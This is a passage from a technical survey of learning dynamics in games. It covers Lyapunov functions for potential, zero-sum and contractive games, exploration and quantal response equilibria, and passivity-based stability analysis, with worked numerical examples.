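All of this assumes that the potential matches the players' incentives exactly. If the match is only approximate, the potential can fall near equilibria, where the gains from switching are as small as the mismatch. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that under fictitious play, if a game is close enough to a potential game, the players' beliefs converge to a small neighbourhood of the equilibria. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how far the game is from a potential game.

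### Adding exploration

Smooth Q-learning does not always raise the potential. Players who have almost settled on (A, A) will still move some probability back to B, which lowers u. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, correct for this by adding each player's entropy, weighted by the exploration rate:

Φ_T = Φ + T Σₖ H(xₖ)

Here H(xₖ) = −Σᵢ xₖᵢ ln xₖᵢ is the entropy of player k's mix, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Smooth Q-learning is the replicator dynamic for a modified game in which action i has payoff vᵢ − T ln xᵢ, and Φ_T is the potential of that game. Φ_T therefore rises at the rate of the variance of the modified payoffs, and stops rising in the interior only when these payoffs are equal across each player's actions, which is the definition of a QRE. Exploration also prevents play from converging to the bad corners,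 because −T ln xᵢ grows without limit as xᵢ approaches zero. Leonardos and Piliouras conclude that play converges to a connected set of QREs, even if the players have different exploration rates.

The theorem holds for a fixed T. If T changes, so does Φ_T, and its peaks can appear or vanish. In the coordination game, every QRE with equal exploration rates has x = y and satisfies

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 3x − 1.

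At T = 0.3 there are three solutions, in which the players choose A about 6%, 18.5% and 99.9% of the time. The lowest and the highest are stable. As T rises, the lower two move towards each other, and at T ≈ 0.321 they merge near 12% and disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. Two players who have settled on B at T = 0.3 and then raise T to 0.33 will end up playing A more than 99% of the time, and lowering T again does not return them to B.

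The players gain from the jump in this game, but they can lose in others. Leonardos and Piliouras simulate a stag hunt with two pure equilibria, one paying each player 3 and the other 1.5. The lower-paying equilibrium is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this means that its action is the better reply to an opponent who picks each action with probability 1/2. When the players raised their exploration and then reduced it to zero, they moved from the higher-paying equilibrium to the risk-dominant one and stayed there. If the players prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration by even one of them leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it pays more. The resulting gain or loss can be arbitrarily large.

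### Payoffs with memory

So far, payoffs have depended only on what everyone is doing now. But drivers may respond to average traffic over the past week, or to a forecast. The payoffs then come from a mechanism with an internal state q. Learning follows these payoffs, which no longer match the slopes of the potential, so the potential can fall.

Counterclockwise dissipativity, or CCW, extends potential games to such mechanisms. The name refers to the direction of the loops that appear when one plots a system's output against its input. Let x(t) be the shares of a large population that choose each action, and p(t) the payoffs that result. The mechanism is CCW if the integral

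∫ Σ ṗᵢxᵢ dt

stays above some fixed bound for every path of x and every length of time. Since payoffs and shares are bounded, integration by parts gives an equivalent condition, that ∫ Σ pᵢẋᵢ dt has an upper limit. This second integral adds up the gains from moving towards better-paying actions. In a potential game it equals the total rise in potential, which cannot exceed the distance from the lowest value to the highest. Without a potential, some closed loop of strategies yields a net gain, and going round it repeatedly makes the total unlimited. In matching pennies, each round of four switches adds 8. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, cite the general result that a game without memory is CCW exactly when it is a potential game.

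For a positively correlated rule, Σ pᵢẋᵢ is never negative and CCW bounds its integral, so the sum tends to zero by Barbălat's lemma. If the rule is at rest only at best responses, play must then approach the Nash equilibria. Hankins and colleagues extend convergence to best-response dynamics and to payoffs that players smooth, delay or anticipate. But these results did not establish Lyapunov stability, so they left open how far a small disturbance could push play before it returned.

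### One function for many learning rules

Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, supply the missing Lyapunov function. They start with a storage function S(x, q), which plays the role of energy stored in the payoff mechanism and satisfies

dS/dt ≤ Σ xᵢṗᵢ − D

where D ≥ 0 is the rate at which the mechanism dissipates this energy. Now let L = S − Σ pᵢxᵢ, plus a constant. By the product rule, Σ pᵢxᵢ changes at the rate Σ ṗᵢxᵢ + Σ pᵢẋᵢ. The terms with ṗᵢ cancel, which leaves

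dL/dt ≤ −D − Σ pᵢẋᵢ.

The learning rule enters only through the last sum, which is never negative for a positively correlated rule. So the same L works whichever of these rules the population uses.

Finding S is the hard part. Jeng and Martins find it for players who anticipate changes in payoffs. In the simplest case, q is a smoothed version of x that follows q̇ = λ(x − q), and the payoffs are

p = F(x) + k[F(x) − F(q)]

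where F gives the payoffs of a potential game with a strictly concave potential f, and k > 0 sets the strength of the forecast. An action whose payoff has been improving gets a bonus. With the right S, the function becomes

L = [max f − f(x)] + k B(x, q).

The first part is the potential gap, which is how far the potential is below its maximum. The second contains a Bregman divergence, B(x, q), which measures how far the tangent plane to f at q lies above f at x. The divergence is zero only when x = q, meaning the smoothed state equals the actual one.

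Two equally good roads show why L needs both parts. Let x be the share of drivers on the first road, and let f = −(x − ½)², so that the first road's payoff advantage without forecasting is −2(x − ½). With k = λ = 1,

L = (x − ½)² + (x − q)².

Suppose x = 0.55 and q = 0.75. The first road is more crowded, but its traffic has been falling, so its payoff disadvantage is 0.1 now but its forecast advantage is 0.3. Under Smith's rule, drivers switch to a better road at a rate equal to the payoff difference, so x rises at a rate of 0.135, away from the equilibrium at ½. The potential gap grows at a rate of 0.0135, but the Bregman divergence shrinks at 0.134, so L still falls.

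L also limits the overshoot. It starts at 0.0425 and cannot rise, so (x − ½)² never exceeds 0.0425 and x stays between about 0.29 and 0.71 under every positively correlated rule. A proof of convergence alone does not give this bound. Jeng and Martins add that a Lyapunov function can help show how closely a finite population follows the differential equation.

The theorem shows that the set of equilibria is globally asymptotically stable under every rule that is positively correlated and whose rest points are exactly the states where all players best respond. Any combination of these rules with positive weights also qualifies, so the rules form a cone. The replicator dynamic does not qualify because it has extra rest points, but a mixture of it with 1% of Smith's rule does. Smooth Q-learning with a positive temperature T does not qualify because it rests at quantal response equilibria (QREs).

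Jeng and Martins also simulate a traffic network with three routes, where the forecasting term acts as a toll on routes with growing congestion. When all drivers started on one route, they left it abruptly without the toll and gradually with it. The toll vanishes once traffic settles, so the equilibrium is the same in both cases.

If f is not concave, some equilibria are not global maxima of f, and L is positive there. LaSalle's principle still proves convergence to the set of equilibria if the memory term meets its own concavity condition. When there are finitely many equilibria, the local maxima of f are asymptotically stable and the other equilibria are unstable. For a single population that plays the coordination game against itself, f is convex, and forecasting with k > 0 violates the condition on the memory term. If k is between −1 and 0, the condition holds, and players respond to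 an average of current and past payoffs.

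## Which function works when the players' interests are opposed?

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Matching pennies, for example, has no potential, meaning no common quantity that both players increase. Such games still have Lyapunov functions, but which function works depends on the learning rule.

### The duality gap

Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected payoff when the players use the mixes x and y. The second player then gets −u(x, y). The duality gap is

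V(x, y) = maxₐ u(a, y) − min_b u(x, b)

where a runs over the first player's actions and b over the second's. It adds up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply. Neither gain can be negative, so V is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. In matching pennies, with x and y the probabilities of heads, a best reply earns the first player |2y − 1| and the second |2x − 1|, so

V = |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|.

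Harris (1998), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play*, used this function to analyse best-response dynamics. Suppose a is currently the best reply to y, and b the best reply to x. The first player's mix moves with velocity a − x and the second's with velocity b − y. Since u is linear in each player's mix,

d/dt u(a, y) = u(a, b) − u(a, y)

d/dt u(x, b) = u(a, b) − u(x, b).

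Subtracting the second line from the first removes u(a, b) and leaves

dV/dt = −V.

When a player's best reply changes, the old and new replies earn the same payoff at that moment, so V does not jump. The gap therefore shrinks as e⁻ᵗ in every two-player zero-sum game, however many actions it has. A gap of 0.6 falls to about 0.03 after three time units.

In matching pennies, play that starts at (0.8, 0.5) has an initial gap of 0.6. Both players first move towards tails. After 0.47 time units x drops below ½, and the second player turns towards heads. The mixes spiral inwards and converge, with changes of direction coming at ever shorter intervals. There are 31 changes by time 3 and 89 by time 4.

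In *Best response dynamics for continuous zero-sum games* (2006), Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin strengthened the result by proving that the set of Nash equilibria is the global attractor. The gap also helps compute equilibria because a gap of ε guarantees that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap* (2025) presents a method that repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces the gap fastest, and proves that the gap shrinks geometrically until play is close to an equilibrium.

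The calculation assumes that both players move at the same speed. If the first player moves twice as fast, V can rise. In matching pennies, it rises at a rate of about 1 when x and y are both just below ½. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) uses weights to fix this. In the matching pennies example, the weighted function 2|2y − 1| + |2x − 1| falls at a rate equal to twice the ordinary gap.

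### The same function for fictitious play

In fictitious play, beliefs move towards best replies in steps that shrink as 1/k. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, in *Time average replicator and best reply dynamics*, write the continuous version as best-response dynamics divided by t. Measuring time by its logarithm turns continuous fictitious play into best-response dynamics, so decay as e⁻ᵗ under best-response dynamics becomes decay as 1/t under fictitious play. Three units of best-response time correspond to a twentyfold increase in playing time.

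Fictitious play actually proceeds in rounds, so the players' beliefs only approximate the continuous path. Ozdaglar and colleagues explain that the beliefs still converge because the errors vanish as the steps shrink, and the Lyapunov function ensures that slightly disturbed trajectories still move towards the set where V = 0. The 1/t rate does not carry over automatically. In matching pennies, the players react a little late to each change of best reply, and the gap typically falls only as 1/√k.

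The result extends to some games with more players. In *Fictitious Play in Networks*, Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016) consider players who each play two-player games against several neighbours. If the payoffs of the whole network sum to zero, continuous fictitious play converges at rate 1/t, whatever the network's size. Without the network structure, convergence can fail even when all payoffs sum to zero.

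### What the replicator dynamic conserves

The duality gap does not work as a Lyapunov function for the replicator dynamic. In matching pennies, play starting from (0.8, 0.5) follows a closed loop, and the gap rises from 0.6 to 0.89 and falls back four times per lap. The KL divergence fails for best-response dynamics. At (0.55, 0.2) in the same game, best responses reduce the duality gap at a rate of 0.7 but increase the divergence from (½, ½) at a rate of 0.26.

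For the replicator dynamic, let (p, q) be a Nash equilibrium and let D be the sum of the KL divergences from p to x and from q to y. Differentiating the first divergence gives −Σ pᵢẋᵢ/xᵢ. After substituting the replicator equation, this becomes u(x, y) − u(p, y), which is what the first player earns now minus what the equilibrium mix would earn against the same opponent. The second player contributes u(x, q) − u(x, y), so

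dD/dt = u(x, q) − u(p, y).

If the equilibrium is interior, all of the first player's actions earn the same against q, and all of the second player's earn the same against p. Both terms then equal the value of the game, which is the first player's equilibrium payoff, so D, the divergence of play from equilibrium, stays at its initial value.

If the equilibrium doesn't use some actions, the first term can be below the value and the second above it, so D can fall. Suppose the first player in matching pennies gets a third action that has a payoff of −½ whatever the opponent does. No equilibrium uses this action, and D falls at a rate equal to half the action's current probability. If the first player starts with probabilities of 0.72 for heads, 0.18 for tails and 0.1 for the new action, and the opponent starts by mixing evenly, D starts at 0.33. The new action dies out so quickly that D can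 fall by at most 0.14 in total, and the players end up circling as in ordinary matching pennies.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, prove that, in general, actions that no equilibrium uses vanish, and play then keeps moving among mixes of the remaining actions. If the only equilibrium is pure, each player is left with a single action and play converges to that equilibrium.

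This convergence to a smaller set of mixes need not be stable in Lyapunov's sense. In the example, the third action beats heads whenever the opponent shows tails. If play starts very near the corner where the player shows heads and the opponent shows tails, the third action's probability can grow from near zero to a large value before it dies out. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* proves that every zero-sum game has a unique global attractor, which depends only on how each player ranks their actions, not on the size of the payoffs. Here the attractor must include the third action, even though its probability tends to zero from every interior start.

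### Why play keeps coming back

A constant D rules out convergence to the equilibrium but does not determine what play does instead. In matching pennies, play follows a closed loop. With more actions, a constant D allows much more complicated paths. In 2014 Georgios Piliouras and Jeff Shamma proved that when the game has an interior equilibrium, these paths are Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

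Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend this to follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules in which each player chooses the mix that maximises its accumulated payoff minus a convex penalty h. An entropy penalty gives the softmax and hence the replicator dynamic. A squared-length penalty gives a rule that can drop actions altogether. The two players may even use different penalties. If s is a player's vector of scores and p that player's equilibrium mix, the conserved quantity is the sum over players of

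h*(s) − Σ pᵢsᵢ

where h*(s) is the largest value of Σ xᵢsᵢ − h(x) over all mixes x. For the replicator dynamic, h*(s) is ln Σ exp(sⱼ), and the expression is the KL divergence plus a constant.

The proof first replaces probabilities with differences between scores. In matching pennies these are the log-odds a = ln(x/(1 − x)) and b = ln(y/(1 − y)), and the replicator equations become

ȧ = 2(2y − 1), ḃ = −2(2x − 1).

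The velocity of a depends only on b, and the velocity of b only on a, because a player's own mix does not affect what each of their actions would earn. The flow therefore has zero divergence, so by Liouville's formula a set of starting points keeps its area as it moves, although its shape may change greatly. In games with more actions, the same holds for volume.

Next, the trajectories have to be bounded. D is constant along each trajectory and would grow without limit if a or b did, so every trajectory stays in a bounded region, which has finite volume.

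Let U be a small set of starting points, and let W be the points in U that are never in U again at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The images of W under the dynamic at different whole times cannot overlap. If the images at times 5 and 8 shared a point, running the dynamic back five units would show that some point of W is in W again after three units, which contradicts the definition of W. The images all have the same volume, and infinitely many of them fit into a region of finite volume, so W must have zero volume. Almost every point of U therefore returns to U, and repeating the argument with longer time steps shows that it returns infinitely often.

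The zero-sum assumption keeps D constant and the trajectories bounded, but the volume step holds without it. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, show that when a single population plays a zero-sum game against itself, recurrence occurs if and only if there is an interior equilibrium. They also prove that play is exactly periodic if it has only two degrees of freedom, as in rock-paper-scissors. In larger games the returns may be irregular, and earlier simulations had shown chaos even in small zero-sum games.

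### Averages settle while play circles

Play never settles, but its average over time does. Under the replicator dynamic, the log-odds between two actions change at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. In matching pennies, the matching player's log-odds return to their starting value after each lap, so the payoff difference, 2(2y − 1), averages zero and y, the opponent's probability of heads, averages ½. In larger games with an interior equilibrium, the log-odds stay bounded, so their total change divided by the elapsed time, which equals the average payoff difference, tends to zero. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's mix, the opponent's average mix makes the player indifferent between all actions in the limit, which is the condition for an interior equilibrium.

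The duality gap shows how fast the players' average mixes approach equilibrium. The gap at those mixes equals the sum of the players' average regrets, because one player's gains are the other's losses. Hofbauer and colleagues show that under the replicator dynamic a player's total regret about an action never exceeds −ln of its starting probability. In matching pennies started from (0.8, 0.5), the largest bound for each player is 1.61 and 0.69, which sum to 2.3. After 100 time units the gap of the average mixes is therefore at most 0.023, while the gap of the current mixes is still between 0.6 and 0.89. Stopping the process and keeping the latest strategies could therefore give a pair that is far from equilibrium.

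Hofbauer and colleagues also explain why averages under the replicator dynamic closely resemble best-response dynamics. At time t, a player's current mix is a softmax of t times the average payoffs so far. As t grows, this mix approaches a best reply to the opponent's average mix, so the averages follow fictitious play with a shrinking error. In zero-sum games the averages therefore converge as fictitious play does, even without an interior equilibrium. With three players, payoffs need not be linear in the opponents' mixes, and the average over a periodic orbit may not be an equilibrium.

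### Making the divergence fall

Exploration makes current play converge as well. Leonardos and colleagues prove this for smooth Q-learning in weighted zero-sum network games. Each player uses one mix against all neighbours, and there are positive weights wₖ for which Σ wₖuₖ is zero whatever the players do. Let p be a QRE and let vₖᵢ(x) be the payoff of player k's action i. Substituting the learning equation into the derivative of the divergence gives

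d/dt KL(pₖ‖xₖ) = Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − pₖᵢ)(vₖᵢ(x) − Tₖ ln xₖᵢ).

At a QRE, vₖᵢ(p) − Tₖ ln pₖᵢ is the same for every action. Since the differences xₖᵢ − pₖᵢ add up to zero, we can subtract this quantity inside the second bracket without changing the sum. The right-hand side becomes

Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − pₖᵢ)(vₖᵢ(x) − vₖᵢ(p)) − Tₖ Σᵢ (xₖᵢ − pₖᵢ)(ln xₖᵢ − ln pₖᵢ).

The second sum is KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ). The first disappears once we multiply by the weights and add up the players. With two players this follows from the zero-sum condition at the four profiles that combine x and p. In a larger network, the sum contains terms in which one player uses x against neighbours who all use p, and these do not belong to a single profile. Leonardos and colleagues deal with them by using the fact that such a network has the same payoffs as one in which each pair plays a constant-sum game and the constants add up to zero. The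 terms then cancel link by link. With D = Σ wₖ KL(pₖ‖xₖ), the result is

dD/dt = −Σₖ wₖTₖ [KL(pₖ‖xₖ) + KL(xₖ‖pₖ)].

The formula for matching pennies with exploration is a special case.

The second divergence in the bracket is never negative, so D falls at a rate of at least T_min times its current size, where T_min is the lowest exploration rate. Hence

D(t) ≤ D(0) exp(−T_min t)

and play converges exponentially from every interior start. The identity also shows that there is only one QRE, because D would have to fall at a second one, where nothing moves. In matching pennies with T = 0.5, D falls from 0.223 at (0.8, 0.5) to at most 0.0015 after ten time units. Near the QRE the two divergences are almost equal, so with equal exploration rates the actual decline is about twice as fast as the guarantee.

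Convergence to a QRE does not imply convergence to a Nash equilibrium. In the asymmetric matching pennies of Leonardos and colleagues, the first player gets 2 if the coins match, −2 from heads against tails, and 0 from tails against heads. The second player's payoff is −2 times the first's. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. In the QRE at T = 1, these probabilities are about 0.32 and 0.54, and the first player could gain 0.24 by always choosing tails. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that in any game, no player can gain more than T ln n by changing strategy at a QRE, where T is the highest exploration rate and n is the largest number of actions. In this example, the limit is 0.69.

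A lower T brings the QRE closer to equilibrium but weakens the guarantee on speed. The bound reaches the same level after 500 time units at T = 0.01 as after ten at T = 0.5. Part of this difference comes from the units, because Leonardos and colleagues rescale time by α/T, where α is the fraction by which an agent updates its payoff estimates each round. Measured in rounds, the guaranteed rate is about α for every T, if the agents share the same α and T. But each update shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to α/T, so the differential equation describes the rounds well only if α is small compared with T, which means slow learning when exploration is low.

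Leonardos and colleagues suggest lowering T slowly enough for play to keep up with the QRE as it moves. In networks, this can also select among equilibria, which may give the same player different payoffs, unlike the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game. In 100 runs without exploration, the even-numbered players in their chain of seven ended at different mixes each time, whereas they reach a single QRE when everyone explores.

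### Games that are almost zero-sum

Players' payoffs in real situations seldom sum to exactly zero. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) studies two-player games in which players move toward slightly randomised best replies. It shows that the mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable under every form of randomness if the game is linearly equivalent to a zero-sum game. In any other game, a mixed equilibrium fails to be asymptotically stable under at least one form of randomness.

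Hussain and colleagues ask what survives when a game is only close to a zero-sum network game. They let δ be a bound on how much the gain from any deviation by one player can differ between the two games. Each player's divergence can then rise faster than before by at most δ, so with N players and equal weights

dD/dt ≤ Nδ − T_min D.

D, here the divergence from the QRE of the nearby zero-sum game, falls whenever it exceeds Nδ/T_min, so it cannot stay above that level in the long run. For a game within 0.1 of matching pennies with T = 0.5, the bound is 0.4, which allows a player's probability of heads to be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. Raising T to 2 narrows the range to 0.29 to 0.71. More exploration tightens the prediction, but in most games it also moves the QRE further from the Nash equilibrium.

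The theorem shows that play stays within a region, but not that it settles there. Hussain and colleagues simulated a three-player contest in which play kept moving near the QRE of the closest zero-sum game, which they find by solving a quadratic optimisation problem. At low exploration rates, the region covered the whole strategy space. They also changed the payoffs at random every 50 steps. Play did not reach a fixed point, but it stayed in the region because the bound requires only that the disturbances remain small.

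### Zero-sum stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the players move between several situations, each with its own payoffs, and their actions influence which situation comes next. They discount future payoffs by a factor γ below 1. A strategy here depends only on the current situation. In each situation, the players face a stage game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with an estimate of future payoffs.

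If both players share one estimate, each of these stage games is zero-sum and the ordinary duality gap still applies. But the payoffs change with the estimate, so the gap may not shrink to zero while they are still changing. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that the payoff from current play eventually stays within about 4Mα of the stage game's value, where M bounds the payoffs and α is the long-run speed at which the estimate adjusts.

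Independent learners form separate estimates, Q¹ and Q², which need not add up to zero. The stage games are then not zero-sum, even though the true game is, and the duality gap can fail. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) introduces a modified function for this case. For a given situation, let W be the sum of the players' best-reply payoffs, and let m be the largest value of |Q¹ + Q²| over all pairs of actions. The earlier calculation now gives

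dW/dt ≤ m − W

so W falls whenever it is above m. The new Lyapunov function is the amount by which W exceeds λm, or zero if it does not, where λ is a constant between 1 and 1/γ. When m = 0, this is the duality gap again.

Both limits on λ are needed. Because λ is above 1, W falls whenever the function is positive, so W soon drops to about λm as the players update their beliefs about the opponent. They update their payoff estimates much more slowly. In the sum Q¹ + Q² the immediate rewards cancel, and each update moves the sum towards γ times the W of the situations that may come next. This target is at most about γλ times the largest current mismatch. Because λ is below 1/γ, γλ is below 1, and the mismatch shrinks to zero. With γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.1, for example, γλ is 0.88.

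In the resulting theorem, Ozdaglar and colleagues state that beliefs and payoff estimates converge with probability 1 to a stationary equilibrium if play visits every situation infinitely often and the step sizes shrink suitably. The theorem assumes that both players follow the same rule. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) lets one player observe the opponent's actions while the other sees only its own payoffs, and lets the two explore and learn at different rates. These differences push the estimated stage games further from zero-sum, and if the players use different step sizes, the proof requires a sufficiently small discount factor.

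## Can one condition on the game guarantee stability for many learning rules?

In both zero-sum games and congestion games, when players shift towards some actions, those actions never become more attractive relative to the ones the players left. Hofbauer and Sandholm call games with this property stable, and later papers call them contractive.

Suppose a large population plays the stage game, and let x list the shares of the population that choose each action. (A player's mixed strategy has the same form, and with several players x contains one list for each.) If F(x) lists the payoffs at x, the game is contractive when

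(x − y) · (F(x) − F(y)) ≤ 0

for every pair of states x and y. It is strictly contractive when equality holds only for x = y.

In rock-paper-scissors between randomly matched members of one population, let the payoffs be w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a tie. The left-hand side then equals −½(w − l) times the squared distance between x and y, so the game is contractive if w is at least l. With w = 2 and l = 1, every action earns 0.33 when all three are equally common. If rock's share rises to 60% and the other two fall to 20% each, rock earns 0.2, while the average of paper's and scissors' payoffs is 0.4.

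Strict contraction requires payoffs that depend on what a player's own population does. In a stage game between two separate players, each player's payoffs depend only on the other's mix. Reversing the change in one player's mix then reverses the sign of the whole expression, so if the expression is never positive, it must always be zero. Matching pennies is contractive in this weaker sense. Hofbauer and Sandholm extend the argument to any number of players.

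A strictly contractive game has only one Nash equilibrium. Small changes to the payoffs can leave a game without a potential function, but they usually preserve the strict inequality that defines strict contractivity. Games close to a strictly concave potential game are therefore typically still strictly contractive.

### A different function for each rule

Unlike potential games, contractive games have no single Lyapunov function that works for every positively correlated rule (a rule that moves play towards better-paying actions on average). Hofbauer and Sandholm collect a separate function for each of six rules, including these four, where F̄ is the average payoff and [a]₊ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise:

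| Rule | Where players move | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) | to actions that pay more than average | ½ Σᵢ [Fᵢ − F̄]₊² |
| Best response | to a best reply | maxᵢ Fᵢ − F̄ |
| Smith | to actions that pay more than their current one | ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊² |
| Replicator | to actions that pay more than average, in proportion to current shares | KL divergence from equilibrium |

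A Lyapunov function for one of these learning rules can fail for another. In rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1 and a population of 60% rock, 10% paper and 30% scissors, BNN's Lyapunov function falls at a rate of 0.065 under BNN but rises at a rate of 0.045 under the replicator dynamic. At 45% rock, 40% paper and 15% scissors, the KL divergence, which stays constant under the replicator dynamic, rises under BNN.

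Some positively correlated rules do not converge. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct one by altering BNN. Players still switch only to actions that pay more than average, but very few switch to such an action if the action it beats is also doing well. At 60% rock, 10% paper and 30% scissors, rock earns 0.2, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.5. Under BNN, more players switch to paper than to rock, and the population moves closer to the even mix. Under the altered rule, almost nobody switches to paper because rock is doing well. Nearly all switchers choose rock, which pays more than average, and the population moves further from equilibrium. Play ends up in a cycle from many starting points.

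In this game the payoffs push the population around the equilibrium, neither towards it nor away from it. Positive correlation requires only that the population move roughly in the direction of the payoffs, so it can still drift outwards. Hofbauer and Sandholm prevent this with a second condition, integrability, which requires the rates at which players switch to each action, as functions of the excess payoffs, to be the slopes of a single function. BNN satisfies this because each rate depends only on that action's own excess payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that under an integrable rule, the outward and inward deviations combine so that the population tends to move inwards as it circles the equilibrium.

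### Energy in a feedback loop

The proof for BNN separates the game from the learning rule. If Γ is BNN's function in the table and R is the sum of all positive excess payoffs, then

dΓ/dt = ẋ · Ḟ − R (F · ẋ)

where Ḟ is the rate at which payoffs change. The second term lowers Γ because the rule is positively correlated. The first is never positive in a contractive game, since it applies the definition to two states an instant apart.

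Fox and Shamma (2013), in *Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity*, turn this separation into a general method. They treat the learners and the game as two halves of a feedback loop. The learners receive payoffs p and produce strategies x, while the game receives strategies and produces payoffs. In control theory, a system is passive if it can store or lose the energy it receives but cannot create any. For the learners, the rate of supply is ṗ · ẋ, and a rule is δ-passive if it has a storage function S, never negative, such that

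dS/dt ≤ ṗ · ẋ.

The δ indicates that the condition uses rates of change instead of the payoffs and strategies themselves. The game needs a storage function of its own with the opposite supply:

dS_game/dt ≤ −ṗ · ẋ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the supply, so S + S_game never rises. A contractive game without memory needs no storage, because ṗ · ẋ is never positive, and S alone serves as the Lyapunov function. (For potential games, counterclockwise dissipativity plays a similar role.)

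Storage in the game becomes useful when payoffs have memory. Take the two equally good roads again, where the first has a payoff advantage of 1 − 2x when a share x of drivers use it. Drivers now respond to a smoothed advantage p that follows ṗ = (1 − 2x) − p, and they switch by Smith's rule. While p is positive, the two storage functions are

S = ½(1 − x)p², S_game = ¼ṗ²

and their sum changes at the rate −½(1 − x)p³ − ½ṗ². At x = 0.3 and p = 0.1, the learners' stored energy rises at a rate of about 0.021, but the game's falls at 0.066. The sum is zero only when half the drivers take each road and p = 0, so play converges there. Fox and Shamma prove that both smoothed payoffs and payoffs with forecasts fit this method when the underlying game is linear with a symmetric, negative definite payoff matrix.

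### Which rules are passive?

*Passivity and Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Park, Shamma and Martins, 2018) gives a test with two conditions. The gradient of S with respect to payoffs, with strategies held fixed, must equal ẋ, which is a form of integrability. Learning must also never raise S while payoffs are fixed. BNN and Smith's rule pass, and so does the logit rule, under which the population moves towards a softmax of current payoffs.

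The replicator dynamic fails. With two actions and a payoff advantage of p for the first, the condition on slopes forces

S = ½x(1 − x)p² + g(x)

where g can be any function of x. If p stays fixed at a positive value and x starts at 10%, the first term grows until x reaches 50%. The choice of g cannot prevent S from rising for every p, because the growth of the first term is proportional to p³ and g does not depend on p. In Park and colleagues' simulation of a three-action game in which payoff differences build up over time, BNN converged while the replicator dynamic oscillated around the equilibrium.

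The replicator dynamic is passive in another sense. The KL divergence from any fixed mix x̄ to the current mix x changes at the rate p · (x − x̄). *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) uses this kind of passivity to bound regret by the energy stored at the start. δ-passive rules need not have such a bound. In the paper's example, one action has a constant payoff of 0.5 and the other has a payoff of sin t. BNN, Smith's rule and the logit rule averaged only about 0.37, 0.45 and 0.36, less than the 0.5 from always choosing the first action.

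The logit rule's equilibria also remain stable in some games that violate the contractive condition. With exploration rate T, the rule loses energy at a rate of at least T|ẋ|², which gives it a margin, and its equilibria are stable if the violation is smaller than that margin. Park and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, no rule can have such a margin, satisfy positive correlation, and rest at exactly the Nash equilibria. Their proof uses a game whose payoffs near equilibrium point directly away from it. A positively correlated rule must then move away from equilibrium, but if the payoffs are small enough, a rule with the margin must converge. The logit rule avoids this contradiction because it rests at QREs rather than Nash equilibria.

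### Learning from filtered payoffs

The rules discussed so far track only the current strategy. In higher-order learning, players also keep variables such as forecasts or averages of past payoffs. In the filtered replicator dynamic that Abdelraouf and colleagues studied in March 2026, players add the output of a filter to each action's accumulated payoff. Their local convergence theorem requires the filter to be strictly passive.

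They also prove global convergence, but only for strictly contractive games with payoffs p = Fx, where F is a symmetric matrix. The proof compares two trajectories of the same system. If e is the difference between their internal states, the same quadratic function e · Pe shrinks over time wherever the two trajectories are. One trajectory can stay at the equilibrium, so every other trajectory must approach the equilibrium.

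The two-road example illustrates the idea without a filter or smoothing. Let z be the difference between the roads' scores, which changes at the rate 1 − 2x. If one trajectory starts with 90% of drivers on the first road and another with 60%, their values of z start at 2.20 and 0.41 and fall at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, so the gap between them shrinks. The squared gap keeps falling for any two different starting points, because the first road's payoff is always lower in the trajectory where more drivers use it.

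The global theorem assumes that F is symmetric, which gives the game the potential ½x · Fx. The theorem therefore covers concave potential games but not rock-paper-scissors. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic network with three routes, play converges to shares of 4/11, 6/11 and 1/11.

### When the filter is not passive

One can test whether a filter is passive by feeding it a payoff that oscillates steadily. The output oscillates at the same frequency but may lead or lag the input. The filter is passive if the lead or lag is at most a quarter of a cycle at every frequency.

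*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, August 2026) proved a converse to the local theorem. If a stable filter is not passive, then for every number of actions from three upwards, there is a strictly contractive game whose mixed equilibrium is unstable. This result needs only an ordinary payoff matrix, whereas an earlier converse in *Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games* (2016) required a game whose payoffs have memory.

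Their example is the filter 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)). Each factor stands for a fading sum of its input, and the output of one sum feeds the other. Each sum delays an oscillation by less than a quarter of a cycle, but their combined delay exceeds a quarter of a cycle at frequencies above √2 radians per unit of time. If the same two sums instead work side by side and the player adds their outputs, the resulting filter is strictly passive. This second filter stabilises rock-paper-scissors in the March paper.

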